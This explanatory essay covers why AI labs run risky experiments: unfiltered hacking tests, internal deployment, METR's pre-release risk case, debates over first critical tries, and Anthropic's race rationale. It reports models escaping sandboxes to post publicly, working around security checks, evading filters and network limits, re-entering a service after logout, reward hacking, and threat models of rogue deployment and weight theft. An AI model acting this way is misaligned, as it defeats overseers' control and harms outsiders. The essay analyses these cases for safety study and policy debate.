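# Dangerous experiments in AI development: why laboratories run them and what they cost in safety

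## What does it mean to take risks on purpose while developing an AI system?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. It ran the test without the filters that block such work in its public products, and it used models that it had made less likely to refuse. OpenAI (2026) wanted to estimate the most its models could do, and the test would not have shown their ability with those protections on.

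AI developers sometimes knowingly accept danger before they release a model, because they want to learn something and see no safer way to learn it. A risky experiment is the training, testing or internal use of a model that its developer knows could cause harm, done at least partly to learn from it. An unforeseen fault in a chatbot does not count, because the developer did not know of the danger. Learning need not be the only motive. A company that trains a larger model usually hopes to sell it, so the same training run is both product development and an experiment.

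Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the few companies that build them. Those at risk include the companies' staff and outsiders, meaning people and organisations that take no part in an experiment but could be harmed by it.

### How developers make and try out a frontier model

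A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The weights are the valuable part of the model, since anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and the network picks up patterns from examples. Because programmers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, developers can find out much of what it can do only by running it, which is why they experiment.

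In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, but the developer has not yet shaped it for any particular use. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

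The developer then refines the base model, in large part through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model tries tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earned a high score. The score can reflect which answers people prefer or come from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a piece of code works.

Designers use a score as a stand-in for what they want, but a model can earn a high score in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which the program learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. OpenAI treats reward hacking as one form of misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developer did not intend and would reject.

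Developers start testing a model well before training ends, and alternate between training and testing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saves snapshots of a model at various points in training and tests several of them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also mentions a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful behaviour, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring.

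Many of these tests involve an agent, which is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to complete a task over many steps. Developers usually confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's actions, such as editing slides. For some tasks, the company also disables internet access. However, a sandbox is itself software and can have faults.

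AI companies often use a model for real work internally before releasing it to the public. This is called internal deployment, whether or not a public release follows, and it also serves as a test. When Anthropic concluded in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 could not replace the company's own researchers and engineers, the most important evidence was that its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work.

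The company then releases the system, either through a website or programming interface that it controls or as weights that anyone can download. Developers keep collecting feedback and updating the system after release. In practice these stages overlap, and a company may use one version of a model internally while it trains the next.

### Five kinds of risky experiment

Risky experiments differ in what the developer exposes to what. That largely settles who could suffer harm, and whether anyone could undo it.

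Training a model more capable than any before exposes the world to abilities that nobody has yet measured. For example, by August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, might reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company held back its largest planned RL run and, as it later reported, restarted it on 28 August under new security requirements. Harm from such a model could reach everyone, and the developer has no way to delete a stolen copy.

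Testing a model with its safeguards removed exposes the test environment, and anything reachable from it, to the model's full abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this when it tested OpenAI models for hacking ability. OpenAI reported that the institute disabled the filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' underlying skill, and left internet access on to make conditions closer to those of a real attack.

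Safeguards can hide much of a model's hacking ability, judging by figures from Anthropic. Filters on its model Fable 5 detect hacking tasks and hand them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic found that Fable 5 scores about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.8 does. In a separate Anthropic test with safeguards off, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.8 fully succeeded in 8.8% of 250 trials, and a stronger model, Mythos 5, in 88.4%. Behind filters like Fable 5's, a model with the skill of Mythos 5 would look roughly as able as Opus 4.8. An unfiltered test can harm the tester's own machines first, then outsiders if the model gets beyond those machines. Engineers can stop a test and rebuild a damaged server, but they cannot make leaked data secret again.

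Some researchers take a risk on purpose by building a model with a flaw they have chosen. They call it a model organism, by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study. A team might train a model to pursue a hidden aim, then ask colleagues who do not know the aim to find it. If the model is weak and does no real work, any harm should stay with the developer, and deleting the model ends it. This is less certain if the model is highly capable, or if someone copies it or puts it to use by mistake.

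A developer that lets agents train or work with real tools exposes live files, accounts and networks to a model whose aims it has not confirmed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes internal deployment and frontier RL training as the work the company had considered riskiest, because both can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. During Anthropic's internal use of Claude Opus 5, monitoring found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to enter a service illegitimately. After a service accidentally logged out an early snapshot of the model, the snapshot tried to guess its way back in.

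Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, and did not consider the risk significant. A rate just below 0.01% would mean almost 100 cases per million outputs, and the figure includes only the cases that monitoring caught. Such behaviour is most likely to harm the developer, followed by outsiders whose systems the agent can reach. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they may be unable to reverse a payment or recall a message sent to a stranger.

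A developer that releases a model in stages gives it first to a small group of users and later to the public, so that it can learn from what they do. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI planned to limit the model's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also reports that it has strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse with each launch since February 2026. That is consistent with learning from use, although more capable models would have needed stronger safeguards anyway. A release can put anyone at risk, including people who never use the product but become targets of those who do. Withdrawing a model that runs on the company's own servers stops further misuse but doesn't repair the harm already done, and the company cannot withdraw weights that people have downloaded.

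Real projects often combine several of these exposures. OpenAI's July 2026 test involved reduced safeguards, agents that could run code, and an unreleased model more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol. In such combinations the precautions depend on one another, because a developer that has removed refusals and filters relies much more on the sandbox.

### Why danger begins before release

In January 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still on the company's own computers. Many companies' safety policies at the time centred on testing a model and satisfying themselves that it was safe before giving the public access. METR compares this approach to crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials of medical devices.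 Such tests make sense where the main danger is to the consumer, and they would make equal sense for AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or from mass adoption.

One risk of training a model is that someone will steal it. Testing before release does little to protect the weights from a thief, who could use the model directly or pass it on. METR points out that a developer can end misuse by customers by closing public access, and can end the risks of internal use by halting it, but a trained model remains worth stealing even if the company never trains it further. Training is therefore much harder to undo than internal use or release.

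A company's own employees might also misuse the model for private ends, whether ideological or practical. METR doubted that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. Tests run after staff have begun using the model come too late to prevent such misuse.

METR's remaining concern was misalignment. An agent with unintended aims might sabotage research, copy its weights to machines outside the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. It might do some of this during training, before anyone had scheduled a safety test.

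The evidence for these dangers was not equally strong. Theft requires only a valuable file and a motivated thief, so it would be a danger even if every model behaved perfectly. Misalignment is a danger only if a model has both the ability and the inclination to act against its developer, and METR described no such model. METR instead compared AI development to research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments demand strict security long before anyone uses the results. The comparison holds only to the extent that the models are as dangerous, and METR limited it to powerful systems that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons.

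METR still thought testing before release was likely to be necessary. It also wanted developers to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to avoid building models that their precautions could not handle. It called for stronger protection of weights, monitoring of internal use, and published policies backed by protection for whistleblowers. It was concerned about secrecy because the public would bear a risk it did not know about or consent to, though it accepted that openness can sometimes weaken security.

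Testing earlier is also a risky experiment, because to find out whether a half-trained model is dangerous, a developer has to give it dangerous tasks, perhaps before its safeguards exist. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it remains hard to confine something much more intelligent than the people who built the sandbox. By the same reasoning, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting) also has to cover the company's own research network.

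In February and March 2026, METR examined the risk from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its findings bear especially on the part of the argument about misalignment. It published them in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises the finding that those agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge. METR had raised this worry itself, and its judgement concerns what could have happened, but it had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to information they had not made public.

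In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Marius Hobbhahn wrote afterwards that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, so he has a professional interest in more testing. OpenAI had commercial reasons to resist his conclusion, but in August it accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. By then it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

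## Why not find the failures by theory or on harmless systems?

If a model can do harm while its developer is still building it, the cautious course would seem to be to work out its failures on paper, or to look for them in a model too weak to hurt anyone. The usual defence of risky experiments is that these methods miss too many of the failures that matter. This learning argument has four premises:

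1. Theory does not predict how trained models fail.
2. Some failures appear only in capable models or in realistic settings.
3. A failure met early does less harm than the same failure met later.
4. Developers can turn what they learn into a fix.

A developer would have no reason to run dangerous experiments if theory were a reliable way to find failures, or if harmless models failed in the same ways as dangerous ones. The developer would also gain little from these experiments if early failures were no smaller than late ones, or if nobody could fix them.

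OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* is an early statement of much of this argument. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that what seems right in theory often plays out more strangely in practice, and that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It therefore wanted to release less powerful systems first and learn from them, to reduce how often society has only one chance to get things right. It wrote that gradual release would also give people and governments time to adapt and to write rules. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of its releases shifted, but it did not say how large a shift that would take.

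OpenAI later moved further in this direction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, it stopped expecting AGI to arrive in one sudden breakthrough and chose to learn from current systems instead of planning for theoretical scenarios. Because OpenAI sells access to its models, each release brings in revenue as well as lessons. That doesn't refute the argument for learning by release, but it gives the company a motive to value the lessons highly.

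### A failure that OpenAI's tests had missed

By 2026 OpenAI was applying the same reasoning to unreleased models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model, monitored it, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured.

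In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest required entrants to submit theirs publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past the sandbox's limits on outside access to make a public submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries built on it. In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve, and worked around a security check that had blocked its first attempt.

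OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that can pause the work and alert the user. The monitor reviews a whole session, whereas earlier controls judged single actions. OpenAI also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, then restored limited access.

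### Comparing the expected benefit with the expected harm

A developer can write the decision as a comparison of average outcomes. Let *q* be the chance that an undiscovered failure later causes harm *D*. Let *d* be the chance that the experiment finds the failure, and *f* the chance that the developer then fixes it. The experiment itself causes harm *H* with chance *p*, and it costs *C* to run. The developer should run it if:

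*q·d·f·D > p·H + C*

Without the experiment, the expected harm from the failure is *q·D*. The experiment has a *d·f* chance of leading to a fix, which reduces the expected harm to *q·(1 − d·f)·D*. On average, then, the experiment prevents *q·d·f·D* of harm. *D*, *H* and *C* have to be in the same unit, such as money or lives.

In an invented example, *q* is 0.1, *d* and *f* are both 0.5, and *D* is 1,000. The benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25. If *p* is 0.08 and *H* is 50, the expected harm of the experiment is 4, so it is worth running as long as it costs less than 21.

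If *f* falls to 0.05, perhaps because the finding is written up and nobody acts on it, the benefit drops to 2.5. That is less than the expected harm of 4, even if the experiment costs nothing to run. The experiment is still just as likely to find the failure. With the other numbers unchanged, *f* has to be above 0.08 for the experiment to be worthwhile at all.

Nobody can measure *q* or *D* for an undiscovered failure, and the result depends heavily on both. If *D* were a million, the benefit would be 2,500 even with *f* at 0.05. Someone who expects a catastrophe can therefore justify almost any experiment, unless the experiment could also cause one. If it could, *H* is as large as *D*, and the condition, leaving aside the cost, becomes *q·d·f > p*. In the first version of the example, *q·d·f* is 0.025, so the experiment would be justified only if its chance of causing the catastrophe were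 below 2.5%.

### Theory, simulation and early failure

Theory has identified kinds of failure better than the first premise suggests. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) described confining an AI as a temporary solution at best, ten years before OpenAI's model got past its sandbox. But theory did not supply the details an engineer needs, such as which model would do this, during what sort of task, and after how much effort, so the premise holds for those details.

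OpenAI's experience also supports the claim that some failures appear only in capable models. Earlier models gave up on the public submission when they met the restrictions in the same contest, but the new model kept trying for an hour. A company that had tested only the earlier models would have concluded that its sandbox was good enough.

The case for realistic settings is weaker. The contest entry came from an internal evaluation, not everyday work, so a long test in a better-sealed sandbox might have exposed the same behaviour without any public effect. Developers can also imitate real use. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) summarises a method in which OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model to estimate how it will behave after release. For coding agents, the method simulates tool use so that the agents do not act on live systems.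 OpenAI says the method improved its risk estimates for several GPT-5 models, revealed one kind of misbehaviour before release, and made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested.

The simulation still relies on records of how people used earlier models, so it does not fully replace live experience, but it does reduce the added benefit of a live experiment. Suppose, in the invented example, that simulation alone has a 0.4 chance of finding the failure, and that adding the live experiment raises this to 0.5. The experiment adds only 0.1 to the chance, so its benefit is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5, barely more than the expected harm of 4.

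An early failure is usually smaller because the model is weaker or fewer people are exposed to it. The unwanted contest entry did little damage, although other contestants had seen it and OpenAI could not undo that. The same persistence would probably have done more damage if it had first been discovered in a model with millions of users. But early failures can still be large, as the danger of theft during training shows.

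### Will the lessons carry over to a much stronger system?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, raised the best-known objection in 2022. An AI has to be safe the first time it is able to kill everyone, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but some problems may not appear in those systems, and others may return after an early fix.

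Yudkowsky developed the point in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Any experiment that people are sure to survive has to use an AI that cannot kill them. A capable AI may also be able to tell whether it could kill them. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower can repay the ten dollars and wait for the billion, so good behaviour in the small test is weak evidence of good behaviour in the large one.

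Yudkowsky's main example from engineering is Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it 330 days into the flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up in the pipes over 11 months, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test on the ground, and knew the relevant physics, but none of its tests reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood its probe, and that the step from today's models to a superintelligence is much larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space.

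A mistake can also destroy the means of correcting it. In 1982 NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a repair. A plan to learn by finding and fixing failures works only if the developer can still make changes after a failure.

Paul Christiano, who also researches how to keep AI under human control, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that there may be a first critical attempt, but argues that developers can learn about it beforehand. He expects experiments and trial and error to teach a great deal. Researchers can study small-scale versions of the failures, including in models with deliberate flaws. He thinks they can even study in advance the possibility that an AI will behave well to deceive its developers. He also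 doubts that ability will increase in one drastic jump, since developers train models continuously as their intelligence gradually increases. Each new system would then differ only somewhat from the last one people had observed.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), distinguishes needing to succeed the first time from being unable to learn in advance. People landed on the Moon at the first attempt because they had practised in similar enough but less dangerous conditions. Carlsmith also proposes trying to avoid the critical attempt, which arises when an AI could take over the world if it chose to. Strong defences and a wide spread of power might prevent any single AI from reaching that position. He thinks preventing a group of AIs from reaching it together would be harder, partly because people may need some AIs to restrain others.

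Yudkowsky replies that he never denied that earlier tests help. In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, several readers conclude that the real disagreement is about whether developers will learn enough from them. One reader argues that the essay's analogies cannot settle how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, which seems right. Careful engineers can fail after extensive testing, as with Mars Observer, or succeed, as with the Moon landing, but these cases don't show how often AI developers would succeed.

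Lessons are most likely to carry over when the next system is only slightly stronger and has no reason, such as hidden aims, to behave differently under test. In the formula, *f* must therefore be the chance that finding a failure leads to a fix that works in the system that could cause harm *D*, which may be much stronger than the one in the experiment. Suppose the developer fixes half of the failures it finds, but only one fix in ten still works in the later system. Then *f* is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the invented experiment does more harm than good.

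### Can a fix make the eventual failure worse?

In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne worry about fixes that work only for a while. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk turns a fall that would break a few bones into one that may kill her.

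Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A safety failure is certain to occur, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected level of power at the first failure, because they delay it.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

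It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a puzzle because the conclusion is hard to believe but each premise looks defensible. They think the usual replies face serious difficulties. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, near-perfect safety gets increasingly hard to achieve, and even if safety and danger grow at the same pace, a temporary lapse will do more damage the later it comes.

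These philosophers and the defenders of risky experiments agree that early failures do less harm, but they disagree about what happens next. After OpenAI repaired its safeguards, it let staff use the long-running model again, and a developer whose fixes appear to work will usually build a stronger system. Cappelen and colleagues add that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which could bring a catastrophe sooner.

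The formula can include postponement. Suppose a fix removes the failure for good with chance *s*, and otherwise delays it until a stronger system causes a larger harm *E*. The fix prevents *D* but adds an expected harm of *(1 − s)·E*. If we again invent numbers and set *D* at 1,000, *E* at 3,000 and *s* at 0.5, the fix prevents 1,000 and adds 1,500, so the developer would have done better to leave the failure alone. In this example, a fix helps on average only if *s* is greater than two-thirds.

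So the argument works against patches that hide a fault and encourage the developer to continue. Teaching a model to pass one test could be such a patch. The argument is weaker against measures that also limit the damage when something goes wrong. The philosophers concede this with a variation on their example where someone fixes handles to the rock face. The handles help the climber go higher, but she can also grab them to slow her fall. A monitor that can pause a model, or a limit on what the model can access, may work the same way.

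The premise that a failure is certain is also doubtful. The difficulties that Cappelen and colleagues describe make perfect safety unlikely if AI grows more powerful indefinitely, but they don't show that 10,000 people will die if developers stop at some level of capability or slow down when safeguards lag behind.

Another weakness of the argument is that it focuses on the first failure, when what matters is the total harm. The three philosophers themselves give the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, where only the first attack can be stopped. Stopping it makes the first successful attack larger, but is plainly right. They reply that with AI, nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and an early disaster might prompt better precautions.

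That answer gives some support to learning from failure, which Cappelen and colleagues otherwise reject. They argue that if safety measures make one climb worse, the measures will make every later climb worse for the same reason. This assumes that each climb is like the last. If a fall teaches the climber something that makes her next fall less likely or less severe, the same reasoning does not automatically apply to later climbs. An experiment is also meant to provide the lesson with far less harm than 10,000 deaths. How quickly organisations put lessons into practice is a fair concern and an empirical question.

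### Evidence that findings become fixes

OpenAI's work on its long-running model is among the more direct evidence that *f* can be above zero. To check its new safeguards, the company replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It also reports that it had seen no serious evasion of safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed.

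These results come from OpenAI alone, which gave no before-and-after rates. It already knew the dangers of the tasks it replayed, and the model did not necessarily repeat the same behaviour in each replay. A monitor may also miss the evasions that matter most. The results are good evidence that OpenAI reduced a known problem in one model, but weak evidence about new problems or stronger models. The changes applied to internal use, and in the month OpenAI described them, its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

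Developers may also lack a reason to fix what they find. Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving the problem of keeping AI under control, so they will not be forced to solve it in time. In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, one reader describes a similar case in the nuclear industry. The reader claims, without giving a source, that before the 1986 Chernobyl explosion at least two people had calculated how that type of reactor could explode. The reader says the authorities considered the technical remedy too expensive and relied on a rule for operators instead. If this is true, the authorities already knew of the danger and did not act on it adequately, so another experiment would not have helped.

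To get better evidence, a developer would first measure how often a failure occurred before and after a fix, on tasks it had not used to design the fix. It would also test the same model without the fix, to learn whether the fix caused the improvement. An outside team could then try to produce the failure in other ways, and the developer could repeat the test on its next, more capable model to see whether the fix had only postponed the failure.

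Developers would also need to publish the findings that led to nothing. A company that announces ten successful fixes might have found 12 failures, which would make *f* about 0.83, or 200, which would make it 0.05. Outsiders could tell which if the company published dated records of what it did after each finding, including any training run or release it delayed or cancelled.

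## Does safety research require building the most capable models?

Even if some failures appear only in highly capable models, and somebody therefore has to study those models, a company that worries about safety could leave building them to others. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI executives, chose to build them itself, and it has become the best-known example of a safety-minded company at the frontier.

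### Anthropic's case

Anthropic set out much of its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It wrote that its most serious concerns might arise only in systems near human level, and that researchers can make little progress on them without such systems. Some safety methods also work only on large models. These include Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question to help a person judge it. Anthropic wanted to see how such methods change as models grow. It also expected that if future models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers could prove this only by working with large models.

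Anthropic added that researchers have to examine the inside of a model's network, train it further and run reinforcement learning on it. Sending the model questions through a programming interface and reading its answers was not enough, Anthropic said, so it had to develop AI systems itself.

Anthropic conceded that building frontier models for safety research involves a difficult trade-off. The company said that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and that it must make every effort to prevent this. But too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began releasing Claude once the gap between its model and the best public systems had narrowed, which suggests that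 it took seriously the danger of spurring on its competitors at the time.

In *Anthropic*, a published note on the company's 2023 essay, the technology researcher Matuschak found no discussion of how Anthropic's actions would affect competing laboratories, or of whether they would pay attention to its safety work. He also thought that Anthropic's founders, funders and staff would all face enormous incentives to go faster, and that a promise to resist those incentives needed much more justification.

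In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development can succeed commercially, so that others start to compete on safety. He also argues that if careful companies did not build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would end up controlling it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he adds that because many actors can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends heavily on how they build it.

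The full case therefore rests on three claims: that safety researchers need to develop models themselves, that a leading company can improve the conduct of others, and that others would build the models anyway.

### Could outsiders study the models instead?

Anthropic is right that a programming interface is too limited for much of this research. But researchers who need a model's weights and the ability to retrain it don't necessarily have to own the company that made it. For its risk assessment in early 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at four companies. Amodei himself now wants frontier companies to bring in independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

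With that kind of access, outsiders could look for dangers that arise only near human level. They could compare several generations of models to see whether a safety method still works. If they found that a model was very dangerous, the public might believe them more readily than it would believe a company with a product to sell.

Developing new training methods is harder for researchers outside the company. The work takes many chips and often many attempts during training, so an evaluator who arrives to check a nearly finished model is too late. The developer can also restrict what outsiders see or end the arrangement. Anthropic's 2023 essay also argues for working inside a company because somebody has to know how to put new safety research into real systems quickly.

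Some safety research requires a cooperative developer. Safety researchers need to start their own only if no existing developer would cooperate. In that case, the argument for starting one depends on what rivals would do and whether a careful company can change that.

### Does a careful leader raise standards or speed up the race?

Amodei says good practices can spread through hiring. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He reports that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

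This is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for researchers. But the account is Amodei's own, and a rival can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. thezvi also worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much recruits care about it.

To gain influence through hiring, a company must attract good researchers, but it doesn't need the most capable model in the world. thezvi says Amodei accepts that a company can race to the top from second place. Anthropic seems to have taken a different view elsewhere. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a list of criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

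A company in the lead gives its rivals a target to catch up with and attracts money that pays for even more capable models. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* In its filing for that sale, Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

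Safety methods can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human preferences, for example, makes a model better behaved and more useful to customers. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people often debated whether work on this method was really safety research. The company believed it was, since later safety methods built on it.

Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic's defenders can cite rivals that copied a safety practice, and its critics can cite rivals that rushed out a product, but neither kind of example shows the company's net effect.

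### If everyone says that others will do it anyway

OpenAI, like Anthropic, treats its rivals' progress as a reason to continue. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described his concerns about losing control of AI but said the company was pursuing recursive self-improvement as "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026. He said some developers carried on because they felt "locked in a race" with others they considered less responsible.

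Suppose two developers, A and B, reason this way while competing for a prize worth 10 points, which stands for revenue and influence. If they make the same choice, they share the prize equally. If only one pushes ahead, it gets 8 points and the other gets 2. Each developer that pushes ahead also raises the risk of a disaster, which lowers the expected results of both A and B by 2 points each. In each cell of the table, A's result comes first.

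| | B holds back | B pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A pushes ahead** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 points by pushing ahead and 5 by holding back. If B pushes ahead, A gets 1 by pushing ahead and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by pushing ahead whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both push ahead and get 1 point each, although they would have got 5 each if both had held back.

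If two developers each push ahead because they expect the other to, both are right, but only because they reason the same way. "Others will do it anyway" can explain why one developer doesn't stop alone, but it is not a reason against both stopping together.

The excuse also fails for a developer acting alone if the added risk is large enough. In this example, pushing ahead always gains a developer 3 more points of the prize and loses it 2 points through the risk its own work adds. If that loss were more than 3 points, the developer would do better to hold back even while its rival pushed ahead. The table leaves out harm to outsiders. If each decision to push ahead also took 20 points from the rest of the world, the two developers would make the same choices unless they cared about that harm for its own sake.

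A safety-minded company can add to the total danger even if it is more careful than its competitors. Suppose A is such a company, and its work adds an expected harm of 1 while B's adds 2. If A stays out, the expected harm to each developer is 2, all of it from B. If A joins, that harm rises to 3 unless B changes its behavior. A reduces the danger only if its example persuades B to cut its own harm by more than half. If the extra competition also makes B hurry, raising B's harm from 2 to 2.5, B would have to cut that harm by more than 60% in response to A's example.

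This calculation assumes that A's harms add to B's. If B's models would cause the same disaster with or without A, A adds little danger, and even a modest influence over B could justify joining. The race objection is strongest if each extra frontier developer is a separate source of danger or speeds up the others.

Other developers' progress also depends partly on the leaders. The Center for AI Safety points out that Chinese companies often reproduce American abilities through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, so a slowdown by American companies would probably slow Chinese developers too. The Center, which campaigns on AI risk, doesn't claim that Chinese progress would stop. But if it is even partly right, the leaders are making it easier for others to build the systems they cite as their reason for continuing.

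A common rule could change the developers' choices. Suppose an authority imposed a 2-point fine on any developer that pushed ahead. If B held back, A would get 4 by pushing ahead and 5 by holding back. If B pushed ahead, A would get −1 by pushing ahead and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both would hold back. Any fine above 1 point would work in this example, provided the authority could detect violations.

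### Could safety research itself make things worse?

Some critics go further and argue that technical safety work can raise the total risk if nobody restrains the growth of AI capabilities. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, gives the argument in four premises. "P(doom)" is slang for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.

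The first premise is that developers with more capable AI improve it faster, because it attracts investment and can help with the research. The second is that reckless developers move faster than cautious ones and are more likely to cause a catastrophe. The last is that, unless governments enforce safety measures, cautious developers will adopt more of them.

Suppose researchers then show that a new round of tests is necessary. The cautious companies adopt the tests and slow down. The reckless ones do not, and their lead grows with each generation of models until the cautious companies hardly matter. The research was sound, but it helped put the most dangerous companies in front. With less safety research, the post argues, the cautious companies might have stayed close enough to compete for the lead. The best outcome comes from strong research and rules that slow everyone down.

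The author considers the second premise perhaps the weakest. Customers and investors might prefer a safer company, and a reckless one might suffer failures that set it back. Safety tests might also take little time, or be adopted so widely that even the worst developers improve. Anthropic's success counts against the premise, since the company built its reputation on caution and still carried out what Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, describe as the largest initial public offering ever.

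However, Anthropic's success counts as evidence only if the company stayed cautious as it grew, and many critics say it did not.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

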